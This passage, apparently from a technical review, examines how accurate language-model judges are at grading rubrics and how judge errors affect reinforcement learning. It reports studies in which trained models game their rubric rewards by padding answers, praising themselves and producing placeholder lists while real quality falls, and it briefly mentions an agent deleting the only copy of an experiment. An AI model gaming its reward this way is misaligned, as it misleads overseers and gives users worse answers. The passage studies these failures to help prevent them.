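Nine annotators graded the agents' 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The three judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only verdicts were met and not met, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when a third verdict was added for partly met criteria.

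They also tested whether the wording of the criteria matters. The original criteria include short examples of what would count. In one version a language model removed these examples, and in another it rewrote the criteria with more detail. The table shows how well Gemini 2.5 Pro then agreed with people, as a range over the three agents' reports.

| Criteria | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
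| Original, with examples | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Without examples | 0.70–0.73 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 0.51–0.56 | 0.37–0.42 |

Examples helped a little, but rewriting did a lot of damage. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation. The experiment doesn't show that this applies to every criterion a language model writes, which would be bad news for training. It seems to compare verdicts on the rewritten criteria with human verdicts on the originals. If the rewriting changed what a criterion requires, a judge could apply the new version perfectly and still disagree with the annotators. The safer conclusion is that when a model elaborates on a good criterion, developers should check that it still means the same thing.

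They also conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. The drop in agreement overstates the problem, because three verdicts are harder to match than two. Random guessing gets a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three. Macro F1 also treats every mismatch alike. If a person marks a criterion as fully met, a judge's verdict of "partly met" puts the reward off by half the criterion's weight, and "not met" puts it off by the full weight. Comparing the judges' total scores with the annotators' would show more directly whether half credit improves or worsens the reward.

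Judges and annotators disagreed slightly more often on references and synthesis than on other kinds of criteria. They disagreed less on mandatory criteria, which is reassuring because those have the largest weights.

### How Peng and colleagues labelled RuVerBench

The human verdicts in ResearchRubrics may contain mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) put more effort into getting the human verdicts right for RuVerBench, the benchmark they introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* RuVerBench came out in June 2026 and has 2,458 cases. Each case pairs one criterion with a finished piece of work and a human verdict on whether the work meets it.

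The 1,615 research cases use criteria from ResearchRubrics and two similar benchmarks, and their reports average 7,100 tokens. The 843 coding cases come from OctoBench, which tests whether coding agents follow instructions such as project rules. For these cases, the judge reads the agent's whole trajectory, which averages 49,400 tokens.

Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that no one could label reliably, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. They also removed criteria that depended on taste or on information the judge wouldn't have. Professional annotators and an internal group then labelled every case separately. The guidelines required them to accept paraphrases but not a passing mention of the topic, and not to count an agent's plan to do something as evidence that it did it. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, and Peng and colleagues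 rechecked the rest before settling on a label. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

### How accurate were the judges?

The test covered 18 models, most of them in their strongest reasoning mode. Peng and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria. A judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

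These are the results for six of the judges on research reports. "Format" covers structure and presentation, "numbers" covers dates and quantities, "logic" covers reasoning and conditions, and "facts" covers factual content.

| Judge, on research reports | Overall | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
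| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 |

In the coding cases, "task" covers the requested changes, "planning" covers how the agent tracks its progress, "tools" covers tool use, and "rules" covers safety and project rules.

| Judge, on coding trajectories | Overall | Task | Planning | Tools | Rules |
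|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 70.8 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 61.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

On research reports, the best judge is about as accurate as a human annotator. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5 on research and 90.5 on coding when measured against the final labels, but they had an advantage because those labels came from their own verdicts. Small models also do well. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which DeepRubric uses as its judge, is only 5.4 points behind the best judge.

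Coding trajectories are much harder to judge, especially for small models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a balanced accuracy near 71 on them, and CM2's judge is an older model of about the same size. This lends some support to the view that the judge's mistakes caused CM2's step-level training to collapse, although CM2's conversations are far shorter than these trajectories.

Judges' scores on individual types of coding criteria are imprecise. For example, only about 90 criteria concern tools, and about 16 of those are unmet if unmet criteria are as common there as elsewhere. A wrong verdict on one of those 16 would move a judge's tools score by three points.

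These figures are also much better than the agreement in ResearchRubrics. The judges are newer, but Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous criteria and checked the labels twice. Rubrics that a language model writes for training won't have been filtered as carefully, so their judges will probably err more often than the judges did on RuVerBench. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, cites a weak judge that wrongly passed 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet science criteria. It wrongly failed 6.8% of met medical criteria and 4.4% of met science criteria.

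### What the judges got wrong

Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' mistakes and found two main patterns. Sometimes the judge accepted partial evidence. One criterion required all of a report's information to fall within 2019–2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because it stated that period, although some of its evidence was older. In other cases, the judge added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right software filter because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

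The leading judges rarely made the same mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and lenient on research.

A panel of different judges could outvote one model's mistake, but only if most of them don't share it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. RuVerBench would be a good place to test panels on rubric criteria, but Peng and colleagues only combined repeated votes from the same model.

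### Prompt wording and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested judging methods with six models on a fifth of the cases. One prompt told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and another told it to require explicit and complete evidence. On research reports, neither prompt changed any model's balanced accuracy by more than four points.

On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The two weakest models did gain the most, but Kimi, the strongest of the six, lost more than GPT-OSS-120B gained. The sample, a fifth of the coding cases, is also small and probably includes only about 29 unmet criteria. Developers should test the wording on their own judge, even if it is a strong model.

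Repeated voting, where the judge reads the same case several times and the majority decides, had smaller and more predictable effects. Five votes added at most 1.1 points on research. On coding, they added 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.0 for Kimi K2.6, and further votes made little difference.

For GPT-OSS-120B, voting eventually hurt. Its coding score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but ended up 3.6 points below a single vote with nine. To see why, let $p$ be the chance that one reading gives the right verdict. The majority of three is right with probability

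$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this gives 0.90, so voting helps. If $p$ is 0.3, it gives 0.22, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. For about a fifth of the coding criteria, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of nine readings. Voting can remove mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, but it can't correct the verdict on a criterion that the judge consistently misreads.

### What a 10% error rate does to a score

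A judge that is right 90% of the time sounds good enough, but a score combines many verdicts. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the judge gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each verdict then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{10}} \approx 0.095$$

The typical error is nearly 0.1, the credit for one criterion. The chance that all ten verdicts are right is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

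GRPO depends on how often the better report gets the higher score. If one report truly meets seven criteria and another meets six, the better one scores higher 60% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 16% of the time.

### Why random errors slow learning and consistent errors misdirect it

The policy can still learn from this judge, because its mistakes are random and the better report wins more often than it loses. Let $a$ be the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly passes and $b$ the share of met criteria that it wrongly fails. If $S$ is a report's true score under an equally weighted rubric, the average score that the judge gives it is

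$$a + (1 - a - b)\,S$$

Every rollout gets the same extra $a$, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. With both error rates at 10%, a true gap of 0.1 between two reports becomes an average gap of 0.08. The signal is weaker and noisier, but averaged over many prompts, the better report still gets the higher reward.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems, randomly flipping the results of a reliable checker. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learned as long as $1-a-b$ was above zero, stopped learning at zero and got worse below it. With a perfect checker, the model solved 20.8% of the test problems. When $1-a-b$ was 0.3, it solved 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on which kind of error was more common. Slower learning can therefore mean a worse model if the training budget is fixed.

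The effect of random errors also depends on which verdicts they change together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used unit tests as a stand-in for rubric criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, each checked by three tests. During training, they flipped 10% of the test results in one of four ways, then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct tests. The score is mainly the share of tests passed.

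| What flipped together | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.884 |
| All results for all rollouts of a problem | 0.883 |
| One test for all rollouts of a problem | 0.881 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 |

Errors made separately on each rollout did the most harm, because they change the ranking of the rollouts at random. Flipping the whole group exactly reverses the update, but this happens 10% of the time, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. The differences between the rows are small, and most rest on two training runs, but they match the mathematics. They also suggest that, when using rubrics, it helps to judge all the rollouts for a prompt in the same way, so that mistakes are more likely to affect them all.

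In these experiments, the errors changed each time the model saw a problem, whereas a consistent error recurs every time. Suppose a judge always passes the criterion "explains what happens to the brine" if the report mentions brine at all. One vague sentence then earns as much as a careful explanation and leaves more room to meet other criteria. Each new question of this kind reinforces the same behavior, so the policy becomes vaguer with more training. Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme case in which a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

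Real judges make both kinds of mistake. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the results. The final score was 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They ran each version once, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates, but a consistent error would produce this combination of rising reward and falling quality.

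A criterion can be wrong even if the judge applies it correctly. The closest experiments use wrong answer keys in mathematics. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained with wrong keys fell well behind those trained on clean data, and that five improved versions of GRPO did no better than the original. For a research rubric, the equivalent would be a factual criterion based on an outdated passage. A better judge would apply the wrong criterion more reliably, so someone has to check the criteria as well.

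Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. On RuVerBench, the leading judges are close to 92% on research reports, but even the best is below that on coding. The experiment used questions with reference answers, and the survey found no training studies of judge errors in agentic tasks, so it would be unwise to treat either number as a threshold for rubrics.

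### Do judges prefer longer work?

A preference for length would be a consistent error, and it would matter for agents that can easily write more or take extra steps. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing for it by adding redundant repeated steps to a copy of a good trajectory and asking the judge which version is better. A judge that picks the padded copy is rewarding length alone. The paper gives no results for this test.

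KC reports results only for ordinary text with repeated sentences. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). These comparisons used ten original texts per language, which is too little evidence to say much about judges in general.

In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may cover more of the criteria, or the judge may favor length itself. Sharma and colleagues note that only an experiment that changes the length but not the content could separate these explanations. KC's padding, which repeats paragraphs the report already contains, would work for this. If a judge passes more criteria for the padded report, the extra credit can only come from length or random error.

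### What it costs to check everything

Take an invented but realistic set-up with 8 rollouts per prompt, a rubric of 15 criteria, and 40 claims per report. The judge answers two questions about each claim, as in DR Tulu's citation reward. If every check is a separate call, the total for one prompt is

$$8 \times (15 + 40 \times 2) = 760 \text{ calls}$$

Most of these calls are for citations, but each of those needs only a claim and a source passage. At 500 tokens per call, all 640 would come to 320,000 tokens. The 120 rubric calls cost more, because the judge rereads the whole report each time. For reports of 6,000 tokens, the options are:

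| How the judge checks the rubric | Calls | Report tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 120 | 720,000 |
| One criterion per call, three votes | 360 | 2,160,000 |
| Up to four criteria per call | 32 | 192,000 |
| All 15 criteria in one call | 8 | 48,000 |

A run as long as DR Tulu's, with 4,000 steps of 32 prompts each, would use about 92 billion tokens under the first option and about 6 billion under the last.

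Peng and colleagues measured how batching affects accuracy. Averaged over their six models, balanced accuracy on research reports fell by 1.0 point with two criteria per call, 3.5 with three and 0.9 with four. Three should not be worse than four, so much of the variation is probably noise. But the losses are small, and four criteria per call looks like a reasonable choice for reports, since it cuts the reading by almost three-quarters. They tested no batches larger than four on reports, so the accuracy loss that would come with the 15-fold saving in the last row is unknown.

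Taking three votes on every criterion looks like poor value by comparison. It triples the cost, and on research it added less than a point for every model. That money would probably be better spent on more prompts, which also average out random errors and give the policy something new to learn from.

Another way to save is to keep separate calls but process the report only once. Many model servers can store processed text and reuse it when the next request starts the same way, so the report has to come before the criterion in the prompt, as it does in the one Peng and colleagues used. The judge still considers one criterion at a time, so this shouldn't reduce its accuracy.

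Such savings matter even more for coding agents, but batching works badly for them. With trajectories of 49,400 tokens, a judge reads 5.9 million tokens to check 15 criteria separately for eight rollouts, compared with about 395,000 if it checks all 15 together. With five criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points of balanced accuracy and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4, which would leave GLM-5.1 close to guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that the evidence is too scattered for the judge to track several requirements at once. Some of these criteria don't need a language model. One requires the agent to read a file before editing it, which a program could check from the list of tool calls with very little compute.

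## Three experiments on reward hacking: when the score rises and the answer gets worse

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers by exploiting judge errors or gaps in the rubric. Suppose a criterion requires the desalination report to compare the energy needs of both water sources and recommend one. If the report makes no recommendation and the judge passes it anyway, the judge has made an error. If the report meets the criterion but puts the recommendation after five pages of history, the judge is right to pass it, but the rubric has a gap because it doesn't penalize the history. A better judge would catch the missing recommendation but still wouldn't mark the report down for the history.

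Three experiments from 2026 examine these failures. In all of them, the models wrote single-turn answers without search or other tools.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran GRPO twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

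Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. (GPT-4o-mini is also the weak judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Its error rates there are shares of all its verdicts, so its error rate on unmet criteria alone is higher.)

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score kept rising to the end, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.6%.

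To measure judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge passed at one checkpoint but had failed 25 steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore greatly reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

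The judges made three kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted an answer that covered the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Rubric writers can avoid many mistakes of the first kind by putting one requirement in each criterion, as CM2's checklists do.

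Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample answers $o$. Then they compare how probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\log \pi(o \mid \text{question}) - \log \pi(o \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

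The logarithms are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, $\Delta$ was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop early. But $\Delta$ measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can't show whether the rubric is missing something.

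### Criteria met, answers worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 prompts, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the reverse happened on only eight.

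Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. These results are consistent with the rubrics encouraging padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by training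 a model on rebalanced rubrics.

### Are judges without a rubric biased too?

A judge without a rubric may still be biased against long answers. The instructions in this experiment encouraged that bias by telling the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of errors rather than their share, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. This may explain much of the result, because answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. Still, a patient who reads four false statements is worse off than one who reads two, regardless of how many true statements the answer contains.

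In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September, two judges compared untrained Qwen3-4B with versions trained on ordinary weighted rubrics. The judges saw no rubric and compared each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent choices.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
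| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra completeness to be worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't, so a judge's preference without a rubric isn't a neutral measure of quality. But both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing, so a general bias against trained models can't explain the medical result.

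Judges can also miss reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) gave a training judge known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy also wrote single-turn answers, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. One model that learned to praise its own answers fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction-following. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, it scored 10.5, about the same as the untrained model's 10.3.

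The objection therefore weakens the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. Each of their three judges preferred the original model, and the loss of conciseness is too large to dismiss. The harm to overall quality is less certain. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the trained model scored much higher on the physicians' criteria. No people compared the answers, so having physicians read a sample of the 304 disputed pairs would be a good way to find out which judgment to trust.

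### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make judge errors harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write single-turn medical and science answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the models also answered questions from HealthBench's hard section or ResearchQA. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token, graded these answers against the benchmarks' rubrics.

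In the 8B medical run, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

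Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. If the judge accepts any bulleted summary as "well organized", the same trick earns the same reward at every step. They therefore drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. All 16 rollouts for a prompt use the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

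This might help because a trick that satisfies one criterion is reinforced less reliably than a broad improvement. Suppose one rollout leads its group because of a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads because of four criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both have an average lead of 2, but the first rollout loses its whole lead half the time and the second loses it one time in sixteen. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

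The table shows the stronger judge's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, nothing hidden | Late, nothing hidden | Late, 30% hidden | Late, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
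| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In the 8B science run, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the average late in training with half the criteria hidden. Stopping at the right time requires occasional checks by a stronger judge or a signal such as $\Delta$, but either looks like a better first step than hiding criteria.

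The smaller gains may also be noise. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once. When they ran the 4B medical model twice with 50% hidden, it scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower score is no better than with nothing hidden. The 8B science model's gains of six to seven points are more convincing.

Rubrics also often repeat themselves. If three criteria express the same requirement, hiding each independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore hid similar criteria together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the 4B medical setting, where the other pair of runs showed the opposite effect.

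Both judges graded against rubrics, so the experiment is mainly about judge error. It doesn't show whether dropout helps with gaps in the rubric, and there is little reason to expect it to, since hiding criteria doesn't add missing ones.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

Even a rubric with the right criteria can produce a misleading score, because a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting minor ones. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four criteria with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. The first requires a clear statement of when the baby needs urgent care. The others require advice on fluids, an explanation of fever and a reassuring tone. An answer that misses the urgent-care advice but meets the other three criteria earns 3/6 = 0.5, the same as an answer that meets only the critical criterion. If the three minor criteria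 are easier for the policy to meet, it will learn to meet those instead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this in models that wrote single-turn answers. When the reward was an ordinary weighted sum, the 4B medical model improved on HealthBench's detailed criteria. But its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, which the paper calls appropriateness, fell by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

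The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the fever example, suppose one group contains the advice on urgent care and fluids, with a combined weight of 4, and the other contains the remaining two criteria. An answer that misses only the urgent-care advice then earns 2/6 = 0.33 instead of 0.5. With all four criteria in one group, it would earn 0. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that sets the group's score to 0 whatever else the answer contains.

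The table shows the average of three runs for each reward, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Reward for the 4B medical model | HealthBench | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, mainly with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
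| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for a fitting answer | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving more weight to the critical criteria recovered none of it, so low weights alone don't explain the loss.

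In medicine, though, letting the judge read the whole list and give one overall rating worked as well as ProRubric's grouping. That approach was also the best version in the original experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The medical results are therefore better evidence against adding up separate verdicts than for grouping in particular. In science, where criteria often require a derivation and not just a mention, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the alternatives that kept the criteria's wording recovered at most 3.2.

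Adding a single criterion to the weighted sum also helped nearly as much as grouping. The criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't count it as part of its method because it closely resembles what the appropriateness test checks. Developers who want appropriate answers have reason to include it for that same resemblance. The result also suggests that the two explanations for the decline can both be true: the rubrics omit something important, and the weighted sum lets the policy make up for criteria it misses by scoring well on others.

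None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can earn reward, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper argues that length isn't the cause, because a shorter length limit barely changed appropriateness. But answers under that limit still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, so the test doesn't rule out length as a cause.

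Another test raises doubts about how strongly ProRubric protects the critical criterion. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum and 2.2 under ProRubric. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points under the weighted sum and 2.2 under ProRubric. Many of the groups had probably failed already, so losing another criterion would not have lowered their scores.

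Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring example answers did better than any of these rewards on appropriateness, scoring 66.3, and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench. However, it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

### Looking for gaps before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), from a different group, describes a method called RubricArmor for finding gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. One model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. For a question about the capital of France, it might write that Paris is the capital and that France is in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

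The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the question alone. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%, so a concrete bad answer seems to help. Policies trained with the revised rubrics on single-turn chat questions without tools scored highest on 13 of 15 measures, though many of the leads were small. The paper didn't track reward hacking during training, so it claims only indirect evidence that there was less of it.

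### From single answers to research reports

None of these experiments trained an agent on long reports, so applying their results to deep research agents is an inference. The inference is strongest for judge error, because DR Tulu and similar agents also learn through GRPO from a language model's verdicts, and a long report contains more passages that a judge could mistake for the required point. Gaps in the rubric also seem likely, because a rubric doesn't cover most of a report's sentences.

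But readers may want breadth in a research report, even if a worried parent doesn't want it in a medical answer. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the goal, the ordinary weighted sum beat ProRubric by 1.8 points with the 4B model and 0.9 with the 8B model. An agent can also look facts up, so its extra claims may be less likely to be false. Some training methods respond to reward hacking as it appears. DR Tulu's, for example, can add a criterion that penalizes copying text from sources.

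Relevance fell in the medical experiment, but Shao and colleagues' figures imply that DR Tulu's relevance score on SQAv2 rose by roughly eight points during rubric training. This isn't conclusive, because SQAv2 has its own language-model judge, but it suggests that rubric training doesn't always make long reports stray from the question.

For agents that change bookings or files, a program can check the result, which avoids some judge errors. The criteria can still be incomplete, as in Rahman and colleagues' example of an agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment. Agents can also exploit rewards that don't apply to single answers, for instance by copying source text to earn citation credit. To test research agents directly, researchers could save reports from several points in training and ask readers to compare them without knowing which came first. If the rubric score kept rising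 after readers began to prefer the earlier reports, the agent would have the same problem as the medical models.
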